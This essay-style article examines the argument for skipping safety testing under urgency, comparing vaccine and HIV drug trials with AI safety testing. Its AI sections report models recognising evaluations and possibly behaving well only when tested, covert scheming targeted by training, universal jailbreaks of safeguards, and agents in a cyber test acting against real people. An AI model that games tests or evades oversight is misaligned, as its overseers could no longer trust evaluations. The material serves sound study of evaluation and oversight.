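# Urgency as a reason to skip the testing of safety measures, in medicine and AI

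## What is the argument from urgency, and what does validation involve?

The argument from urgency is the claim that people should use a safety measure untested or half tested because the danger it is meant to stop will arrive before a test can finish. Doctors, patients and officials have long made this argument about drugs for fatal diseases and vaccines during epidemics. People now make a similar argument in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. A safety measure is anything people use to prevent harm, such as a vaccine, a drug, a training method for an AI model, a filter on its answers or a system that monitors its actions. Validation means gathering evidence that a measure works, and does no unacceptable harm, in the conditions where people will use it.

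Some people made the argument unusually openly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a letter to a bioethics journal, Stoeklé and Hervé wrote that "Ethics is only useful if you have the time", and that nobody had it. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020) cited the letter to oppose it in *Back to WHAT?*. In *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, London and Kimmelman (2020) rejected a milder form of the argument, the perception that a crisis calls for exceptions to high scientific standards.

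In AI, the argument usually rests on short timelines, the view that AI able to do most expert work, or to cause a catastrophe, will arrive within a few years. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if present trends continue "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while the US Congress can take several years to act. But people who expect short timelines can still support testing. Amodei wants the law to require outside testing of the most powerful models.

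Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger will arrive by a certain date.
2. A full test of the safety measure would end after that date.
3. Using the untested measure is better than doing nothing.

Therefore, people should use the measure now, without the full test.

Any one of these premises can be false while the other two are true. The date of the danger, for example, is a forecast, and experts disagree about such forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, keep its current rate or accelerate dramatically. If the danger turns out to be five years away instead of one, there was time for the test. The premise is better supported in an epidemic, because people are already falling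 ill, but the number who will fall ill by a given month is still a forecast.

The time needed for a test or its shortcut is also an estimate. In 2020 some researchers proposed challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers after giving them an experimental vaccine. Such a trial normally needs only 10 to 50 people and produces results much faster than a large field trial. But Solbakk and colleagues also record the objection that a robust challenge model for the new virus might take one to two years to develop, when ordinary large trials were about to begin. On those figures, the shortcut would have saved no time. Poor studies can waste time too. In McGill University's *Crises are no excuse for lowering standards of clinical research* (2020), London and Kimmelman said that rigorous research can be "the most efficient way" to establish the causal facts that doctors rely on.

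An untested measure may be worse than doing nothing. It may injure people, or it may fail while they give up other precautions because they trust it. A virus spreads whether or not a vaccine exists, but an AI company often decides when its model reaches the public. If the company releases a model because it has an untested filter, and would otherwise have held the model back, the proper comparison is with a later release, which may well be safer. The company can reply that a less cautious rival will release a similar model anyway. Bengio and colleagues describe this sort of competition, in which a developer that delays for more testing risks losing market share. Whether the reply succeeds depends on how close the rival is to releasing such a model.

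Even if all three premises hold, they support using the measure but give no reason to stop testing it, and people can often do both at once. The argument from urgency is still serious because waiting also harms people, so its premises need checking case by case. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

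### The steps of validation in medicine

In *Vaccine Development*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs and vaccines in the United States, describes the sequence it expects developers to follow. Scientists first test a candidate in the laboratory and in animals. The FDA reviews those results and the product's quality before it allows studies in people. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers and looks mainly for adverse reactions as the dose increases. In phase 2, researchers give various doses to hundreds of people of differing health and background, typically alongside a control group, to learn about common short-term side effects and the immune response. In phase 3, which involves thousands of people, researchers compare the number of disease cases in the vaccinated and control groups, and less common side effects begin to show.

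Manufacturing has separate checks, because a good trial result is of little use if the factory cannot reproduce the vaccine. FDA investigators examine the plant, and the maker must show that successive batches match. FDA staff then weigh the benefits and risks for the people who will receive the vaccine, sometimes consulting an outside committee whose advice is not binding. After approval, surveillance systems monitor for harms too uncommon or too slow to appear in the trials, and no batch may leave the factory until the FDA releases it. The FDA's *The Drug Development Process* describes the same broad order for drugs. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems, but the FDA sets no predetermined timeline for vaccines and notes that development tends to go faster when scientists understand the disease well.

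### The nearest counterparts in AI

AI developers have no such settled sequence. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, roughly outlines three steps: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers use the term "pre-deployment testing" for the work they do before release.

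Part of that work measures dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. In another part, known as red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt its attacks to the model, but its results are hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding nothing does not show the risk is low, and that the outcome depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has.

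Testers can also attack the safeguards and measure how long it takes to get past them. AISI did this with "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its red team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

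Of the parts of medical validation, outside replication has the weakest counterpart in AI. The FDA receives a vaccine maker's data and generally gets samples from each lot, so it can repeat the tests. Independent AI researchers rarely have comparable access. Bengio and colleagues point out that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, that companies withhold much of the relevant information, and that they have internal models more capable than any the public can use.

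Monitoring AI systems in use resembles the surveillance of vaccines. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI system review the actions and written reasoning of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), so that they can stop the agent before it does damage. The monitor is therefore both a source of evidence and a safety measure, and it needs validation too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

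### Testing a model and testing its safeguard

Debates about AI often confuse pre-release tests of how dangerous a model is with tests of whether its safeguard works. Measuring how deadly a virus is does not test the vaccine. Similarly, a company can know a great deal about what its model can do in biology but little about whether its filter would stop a determined user.

This difference mattered for several releases in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released new models with additional safeguards after pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The case for release then depended on how well those safeguards worked, and they found limited evidence on how safeguards perform across the varied ways people use AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes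 the institute's tests as a search for both weaknesses in safeguards and security risks from the models.

The two tests are harder to separate when the safeguard is a kind of training, because the training changes the model being tested. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained models against scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the possibility that this awareness produced part of the improvement. A model that recognises a test may behave well while the test lasts. The lower rate of misbehaviour is therefore evidence of how the model behaves under test conditions, but much weaker evidence that the safeguard works outside them.

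### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

AI has no equivalent of phase 1 to 3 clinical trials. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate" at which regulators could eventually authorise a model or order more tests, and Amodei's plan would let the government block a model that presents unacceptable risks. Until developers and regulators agree on phases, a full test of an AI safeguard is hard to define, so a developer can easily deny having shortened one.

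The FDA requires one lot of a vaccine to match the next, but an AI product also changes over time. Providers release new versions of the model, the organisations that use it adjust its instructions, and the documents it draws on change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) contrasts this with the usual clinical validation of AI, which often assumes a fixed model and a single trial. One remedy it describes is to run the model alongside existing work and record its outputs without acting on them, so that no patient is at risk. An organisation could repeat this after each change.

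Testers also cannot list all the uses of an AI system in advance. A drug has an approved purpose, whereas developers design many AI systems to be open-ended, and the same input can lead to different outputs. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats both features as special difficulties for AI testing. It adds that medicine has a milder version of the problem, since doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes and to kinds of patients the trials barely covered.

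Unlike a virus, an AI model can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

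Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test. There is less evidence on whether models act on that recognition. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous tasks including robot control, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the other episodes. This is a correlation, and suspicion did not always make the model careful. In one episode it guessed that it was in a simulated test and considered refusing, but carried out the operator's instruction anyway. Testers also cannot count on models to voice their suspicions. According to figures cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when AISI asked it afterwards, but mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time.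 The corresponding figures for the earlier Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%.

AI tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

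### Five ways to shorten testing

People who accept the argument from urgency still have to decide what to cut. They have five options, which they can combine.

| Way of shortening | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Starting one testing step before the previous one has finished | Researchers begin a phase 3 vaccine trial while phase 2 is still running |
| Shrinking | Testing on fewer people or cases, or for less time | A trial follows its patients for two months instead of two years |
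| Substituting | Measuring something quicker in place of the outcome that matters | Researchers measure antibodies instead of counting infections |
| Deferring | Moving a test to after the measure is in use | A regulator approves a drug on condition that its maker runs another trial later |
| Omitting | Dropping a test altogether | A company releases an AI model with a new filter that no red team has attacked |

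Some of this is routine. The FDA describes overlapping phases as "not uncommon" even outside emergencies, and it accepts adaptive trials, which use early results to make a study smaller and shorter under strict statistical rules. Researchers also shrink studies without such rules. *Following the science?*, a comparison of 168 clinical papers from the first wave of the pandemic, found smaller samples, shorter follow-up and signs of poorer method in the COVID-19 research. It describes the choice of design as partly excusable, but not the incomplete reporting. Amodei would like regulators to prepare for more substitution, for instance by accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests once the predictions work. Deferring a test carries the particular risk that nobody ever runs it, which amounts to omitting it.

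### Four questions for any case

Every case of shortened testing, in medicine or in AI, raises the same four questions:

1. What deadline did people claim?
2. Which step did they shorten?
3. What harm followed?
4. Would the missing step have caught it?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because harm that follows a shortened test may not have been caused by the shortening. A trial of a few thousand people would probably miss an injury that affects one person in 100,000, so completing it would have changed little. Even a perfect trial can miss a fault in a single batch, which only manufacturing checks would find. The absence of harm is also ambiguous, because a developer who skips a test and has no disaster may have had a sound safeguard or may not yet have faced the danger it was meant to prevent.

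## What can a short or small test fail to detect?

Whether a skipped test would have caught a particular harm depends on how rare the harm is, how soon it begins and whether the same illness occurs naturally. Researchers can often work out in advance what a test of a given size and length is likely to miss.

### Rare harms

Suppose that researchers give a vaccine to n people and that none of them suffers a certain injury. The injury may still have a rate above zero. If each person has the same probability p of injury, and one person's injury does not affect another's, then each person escapes with probability 1 − p and all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits a clean result reasonably well, statisticians usually ask at what rate a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

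(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in 1983 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, although Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, trace discussion of it in medical journals back to 1975. The rule is fairly accurate even for small groups. With 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

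If none of the 30,000 people vaccinated in a trial suffers a particular injury, the true rate of that injury could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, vaccinating 100 million people would cause 10,000 injuries. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000, researchers must vaccinate about 300,000 people. With 30,000 people, the chance is about 26%.

Surgeons have made the mistake that the rule is meant to prevent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

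Regulators accept that trials can miss rare harms even when there is no emergency. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), they expect about 1,500 people to take a drug before its approval if it is meant for the long-term treatment of a condition that does not threaten life. They do not expect the trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

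The upper limit is also easy to misuse. It is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends combining the trial result with whatever else is known about the risk. If 30,000 people receive a vaccine and none suffers a particular injury, someone weighing the vaccine against an epidemic should not treat the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 as the expected rate of that injury. But the 30,000 clean results are less reassuring if a similar vaccine has already caused it.

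### Harms that also occur naturally

One case is enough to link an illness to a vaccine only if the illness never occurs without the vaccine, and most illnesses do. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, appeared after the 1976 swine flu vaccination in the United States, but roughly 1 person in 100,000 develops it each year without the vaccine. According to *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, about 12 cases would occur by coincidence within six weeks of vaccinating 10 million people. The same paper reports that Israel interrupted a flu vaccination campaign in 2006 after four people died within a day of vaccination, and that the deaths turned out to be coincidental.

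Researchers must therefore show that the vaccinated group has more cases than the unvaccinated group by a margin that chance would rarely produce. Call the background rate b and the rate added by the vaccine d. With two groups of equal size, the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a standard approximation is:

people needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × (2b + d) / d²

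If the background rate b and the vaccine's added risk d are both 1 in 100,000, each group needs about 2.35 million people. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching total of more than 4.7 million. If the condition never occurred without the vaccine, 300,000 vaccinated people would probably have produced a case. If the background rate were ten times higher and the vaccine added the same 1 in 100,000, the total would rise to about 33 million.

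A fixed number of extra cases is harder to see when the illness is already common. Hammad and colleagues observe that a higher background rate can make a study more powerful, but that holds for relative increases. Doubling the rate of a common illness adds many cases, which makes the increase easy to see.

RotaShield, a first-generation vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, entered use in the United States in 1998. During its trials, a few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, but the excess was not statistically significant. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that officials listed it as a possible side effect and watched for it, then suspended vaccination within a year, after 15 reports. The vaccine turned out to cause about 1 extra case per 10,000 recipients.

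Merck then designed a trial of its own rotavirus vaccine around this one harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a four-year study of about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. The planners still expected only 8 cases among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine did no harm. With so few cases, they aimed only to rule out a more than tenfold increase in risk. In their simulations, a sixfold increase would almost certainly have stopped the trial early, but the trial could miss smaller increases.

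The vaccine and a competitor each passed a large trial. Surveillance in some countries later linked both to 1 or 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. The trials were designed to exclude a risk as large as RotaShield's, and they did, but they were too small to detect this smaller risk.

Merck's researchers also knew which illness to look for, whereas nobody knew to look for the narcolepsy that followed a pandemic flu vaccine in 2009 or the rare blood clots that followed AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Cauchi, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events*, conclude that phase 3 trials could not have detected those clots. By June 2021 the United Kingdom had recorded 390 cases after an estimated 24.6 million first doses, or about 1 case per 63,000 first doses. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed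 about 190,000 vaccinated people to have a good chance of seeing even one case.

### Harms that begin late

Adding participants does not help a trial detect a harm that begins after follow-up ends. If an injury starts in the third year, a two-year trial will miss it whether it has 100 participants or 10 million. This limit is easy to miss when follow-up is reported as total person-years. Following 12,000 people for a month gives 1,000 person-years, as does following 1,000 people for a year, but only the year-long study can detect an injury that starts in the sixth month.

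In the phase 3 trials of the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, acute adverse events were similarly infrequent in the vaccine and control groups during the first two years. *Dengue vaccine* reports that in the third year, Asian children who had received the vaccine at ages 2 to 5 were 7.45 times as likely as the control group to be hospitalized with dengue. There were so few cases that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 314.

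A second dengue infection tends to be more severe than the first. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act as a silent first infection, so the child's first natural infection behaves like a second one. This probably explains the delay, since the harm cannot appear until the child catches dengue. *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of a US advisory committee, gives hazard ratios for hospital admission (the rate relative to a comparison group) among previously uninfected children aged 9 to 16. The ratio was 0.77 over the first two years and 2.64 in the third. Both estimates are too uncertain to establish an effect on their own, but the pattern fits the explanation.

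Among previously uninfected children under 9, this harm amounted to about 22 to 40 excess hospital cases per 1,000 vaccinated after six years, according to *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines*. That is at least 200 times RotaShield's excess. The trials tested too few previously uninfected children and followed them too briefly, but even a much larger two-year trial might have looked reassuring.

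Waiting would have done harm too. The Philippines vaccinated 830,000 children, and *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that about 125,000 of them had never had dengue. It also estimates that over five years the vaccine would prevent about 18 hospital admissions among previously infected children for each one it caused among children who had never been infected. A longer trial, with blood tests for past infection, could have shown doctors which children to vaccinate.

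Regulators' usual protection against late harm is modest. The European Medicines Agency recognizes in its guideline that some serious reactions may begin only after six months of treatment, and it accepts a group of 100 patients treated for a year. If none of them has a serious reaction, the upper limit on the rate of such reactions is 3% a year by the rule of three.

### Why an event-driven trial can be quick

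Some trials finish early without losing evidence of benefit. In a vaccine trial, that evidence comes mainly from comparing the number of cases in the vaccine and placebo groups. An event-driven trial therefore ends after a set number of cases rather than on a set date.

Suppose the target is about 150 cases and 15,000 people receive a placebo. If 1% of them catch the disease each year, the placebo group alone reaches the target in about a year. If 4% catch it each year, that takes about three months. Cases in the vaccine group also count towards the target, so the trial would end somewhat sooner.

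Vaccine trials often aim for 150 cases because that many can usually distinguish an effective vaccine from a much weaker one. If a vaccine prevents 60% of cases and the groups are equal in size, about 107 of the 150 cases will be in the placebo group and 43 in the vaccine group. If it prevents only 30%, the split will be about 88 and 62. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* calculates that 150 cases give about a 90% chance of ruling out an efficacy of 30% or less when the true figure is 60%. That chance depends on the number of cases and hardly at all on how long they took to occur.

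A vaccine can still fail a quick trial of this kind. *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that enrolled about 31,000 people, with an interim analysis planned at 75 cases. Infections rose so fast that the count passed 150, which triggered the final analysis, before the researchers could do the interim one. The estimated efficacy was 28.2%, below the 30% they had set as the threshold for success.

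An event-driven trial gets its speed from the epidemic, so it is less useful against a danger that has not yet arrived. It also doesn't reveal late harms any sooner or show how long protection lasts. Zhu and colleagues stopped counting infections for the efficacy analysis in July 2022 but collected safety data until June 2023. Pfizer's COVID-19 trial was also event-driven. Measuring antibodies instead of infections would have been even faster, but such stand-ins, known as surrogate endpoints, have misled regulators before.

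### What a clean result shows about an AI model

AI developers often test a model with a fixed list of harmful requests and report how many it answered. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs applies the arithmetic of rare harms to such tests. Kaur builds on Hanley and Lippman-Hand's bound and claims no new mathematics.

Kaur compares two possibilities. Either the model produces harmful output at a worrying rate p, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the worrying rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. For n prompts with no harmful output, it is:

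likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly a clean result favours the acceptable rate. To push it down to a chosen level t, testers need:

n ≥ ln t / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)], or roughly −ln t / [p(1 − r)]

The number of prompts therefore rises tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer. The table uses r = 0.5 and a list of 520 prompts, the length of the widely used test AdvBench.

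| Worrying harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Suppose someone starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts should lower their probability for it from 50% to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, their probability should fall only to about 43%. A developer's report of "no harmful outputs" therefore gives useful evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

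How low the ratio must be depends on what is at stake. In Kaur's example, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 for one that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum and concludes that no such list could be long enough to test for some very rare harms. That limit is an assumption. Computers can generate millions of prompts far faster than doctors can recruit patients, but making the prompts independent of one another is much harder.

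### Why a sharper test is worth more than a longer one

Testers can get more evidence from a method that separates safe from unsafe models well. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, it fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failed attack has a likelihood ratio of one ninth. A fixed list would need about 2,200 prompts, all with harmless responses, to provide the same evidence, assuming that an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe model never does.

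A team's high success rate at breaking models does not by itself make its failures good evidence that a model is safe. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts, each started afresh, would provide slightly less evidence than one failure by the sharper team. If it broke 90% of both, its failures would provide no evidence. These percentages are illustrations, and Kaur does not claim that any real team achieves them.

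Testers can estimate how often a method catches unsafe models by trying it on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate because testers need models they know are acceptable.

If testers can reproduce a harmful output, they have shown that the model can produce it, however many other prompts it answers safely. A test that finds no harmful output doesn't show that the model is incapable of producing one.

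### When the assumptions fail

The formulas for prompt lists assume that each prompt is an independent trial. But writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. If each template yields 25 prompts and answers within a template have a modest correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. When an expert makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, those attempts are not independent either and count as one campaign.

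Published results can leave the number of trials unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2, which described harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers could not calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

The test inputs must also resemble real use. A model could pass every prompt in a test and still fail often on kinds of requests that the testers never tried. Kaur compared two popular test lists with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users. The test prompts may be closer to what deliberate attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to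 compare them with.

Finally, the model must behave in the test as it would elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that models can often recognise tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test poses much the same problem as a vaccine whose harm begins after follow-up ends. More prompts of the same kind will not reveal the bad behaviour. Trying the method on a reference model may not reveal it either, because the reference model may be worse at recognising tests. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the calculation overstates the value of a clean result, and testers cannot correct it without knowing how often the model recognises the test and how its behaviour then changes.

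## What happened when drugs were approved before full trials?

### HIV and the case for early access

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS had one approved drug, AZT. Many could not tolerate it, and it cost as much as $800 a month, according to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*. On 11 October 1988, the protest group ACT UP shut down the FDA's headquarters outside Washington over slow drug approval, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Action on AIDS*.

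The activists had a strong case. A trial that counts deaths has to run until enough patients have died, and a patient with a year or two to live would probably not survive to use the result. An untested drug might kill that patient sooner, but the patient would die without treatment too. Activists argued that the patient should choose whether to take the drug, since the patient bore the loss either way. Many patients could not join a trial because they lived too far away or did not meet the entry criteria.

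Refusing access did not stop people from taking untested drugs. Thousands bought ddC, an experimental antiviral, on an underground market. *Access versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) reports that when FDA staff analysed samples, they found anything from none of the drug to ten times the recommended dose, which could cause permanent nerve damage. Mark Harrington was a leading member of the Treatment Action Group, which grew out of ACT UP. The activists did not want to abolish testing. One of them, Jim Eigo, told a federal committee in 1989 that ACT UP opposed "the radical deregulators of the right", who would have let ineffective drugs onto the market.

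The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, largely accepted the argument. In his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994), he described how the agency had handled ddI, the second AIDS antiviral. Patients who could not join a trial began receiving it in September 1989 through the "parallel track". Kessler put their number at 26,000, though Harrington gives 16,000. In April 1991 the manufacturer, Bristol Myers, applied for approval with only uncontrolled phase 1 studies of 170 adults and 98 children. Results from controlled trials were due within a year, but officials judged that this would be too late for many patients.

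Researchers on one of those trials therefore let the FDA see their early counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. After eight weeks, patients who had switched from AZT to ddI had gained about 15 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, while those still on AZT had kept losing them. The FDA approved ddI in October 1991 and said it would withdraw the drug if the expected benefit did not appear. By April 1992 the company had persuasive evidence that patients did better on ddI, and the FDA could recommend a lower, safer dose.

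Early access thus gave people a drug that worked, some of them two and a half years before anyone could show that it did. The benefit was modest, and ddI occasionally caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. Harrington argues that a much larger initial trial would have shown whether the drug worked in six months instead of three years, and given thousands of people access through the trial. Patients would have had to let chance decide their treatment. Kessler warned that people who saw a new drug as their only hope might not agree to this, especially if they could get the drug elsewhere.

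### The 1992 rule and the promises behind it

In December 1992 the FDA turned its handling of ddI into a general rule, called accelerated approval. For a serious or life-threatening disease, a company could win approval by showing that its drug changed a surrogate endpoint, such as a CD4 count, that was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients lived longer or stayed healthier. If it failed to show such a benefit in reasonable time, the FDA could revoke the approval.

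The rule allows approval on substitute evidence and defers the full trial until afterwards. David Feigal, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, told activists that the agency wanted "only a different kind of data", not less of it, according to the Treatment Action Group's notes of the meeting. His claim holds only if the later trial takes place.

ddC was the first drug to pass formally through the new route. Harrington, who represented people with AIDS on the advisory committee in April 1992, admits in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (2001) that he voted for ddC in combination with AZT despite having seen no evidence that it was safe or effective, because patients had so little else. In the one solid study, twice as many people died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. Roche, the manufacturer, promised a series of follow-up studies in return for approval but, by Harrington's account, never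 carried them out. A separate trial in 1993 disappointed those who had expected people already treated with AZT to do better on both drugs than on AZT alone.

Incentives explain much of this. A company already selling a drug can lose a great deal from a trial that shows no benefit, and patients who can get the drug from a doctor have less reason to enter one. But early access can still produce useful evidence. When Bristol Myers gave a later drug, d4T, to 27,000 people on the parallel track, it compared two doses and learned that the lower one was safer. The company's confirmatory trial, however, was too small to show whether d4T was better than AZT.

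### The dispute over saquinavir

In 1994 some of the same activists asked the FDA to slow down. Roche was preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of the protease inhibitors, which attack a different HIV protein than AZT and related drugs do. Roche's main evidence was a six-month trial of 302 people, and only about a third of them took the three-drug combination that looked best. The trial was too short and too small to show any difference in illness or survival.

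In *Letter to David Kessler* (16 June 1994), the Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three other AIDS organisations objected to the early approval of saquinavir, a protease inhibitor. They argued that patients take a risk whether or not they use a poorly tested drug. Those who refuse it may lose months of life, while those who take it may waste time and money on something no better than a placebo, or worse. The signatories also feared that once saquinavir was approved, investigators might feel obliged to compare every later protease inhibitor with it, although nobody knew whether it worked. They also had little reason to trust another promise from Roche, given its record with ddC.

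They proposed a large, simple trial that would also provide access. It would compare two doses of saquinavir with a placebo, admit almost anyone with a CD4 count below 500, and let participants take any of the older drugs they wanted. People who had run out of treatments would get saquinavir through a separate study. TAG had 18,000 participants in mind, according to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*. Spencer Cox, one of the signatories, told Time in *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*, "We were naive. There are standards for a reason."

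Many other activists were furious. POZ's *TAG ACT UP in Hot Fax War* reports that the letter aroused widespread fear that patients were about to lose a promising treatment. At a two-day FDA hearing that September, TAG was clearly in the minority. Nobody ran a trial of 18,000 people, but Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 to 3,000 participants. A rival company, Abbott, tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in a trial that TAG had helped to design. In February 1996 Abbott announced that adding ritonavir to older drugs had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

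The FDA approved the HIV drug saquinavir in December 1995 after a 97-day review. By then Roche, its maker, had data on more than 900 people. The FDA (1995) reported an average gain of 30 to 40 CD4 cells over 16 weeks, compared with a normal count above 800. CD4 count was a surrogate for clinical benefit, which trials already under way were designed to measure.

Harrington believes that the delay prevented serious harm. If saquinavir had gone on sale in 1994, thousands of people would have taken a drug too weak to suppress the virus, and their HIV could have developed resistance that extended to the stronger protease inhibitors of 1996. His estimate is plausible, but he was a leader of the campaign. The delay may also have cost lives. In May 1996 Roche reported that saquinavir, the weakest drug of its class, prolonged survival in patients with advanced disease when they took it with an older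 drug. Some people who died in 1994 and 1995 might have lived longer with it.

Part of the trouble began in phase 1, when Roche did not raise the dose high enough to find where side effects would limit it. Most of the drug never reached the bloodstream. A larger trial of the same dose would have measured this weakness accurately but not fixed it. Roche did not release a much more potent capsule until late 1997. Harrington thinks proper dose-finding at the start could have brought this version to market in 1995, so skipping that step probably delayed the useful drug.

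### How a surrogate can mislead

By 1994 Kessler had conceded that CD4 counts predicted patients' outcomes less well than the FDA had hoped. He cited the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US National Institutes of Health had begun in 1987, to show how badly a surrogate endpoint can fail.

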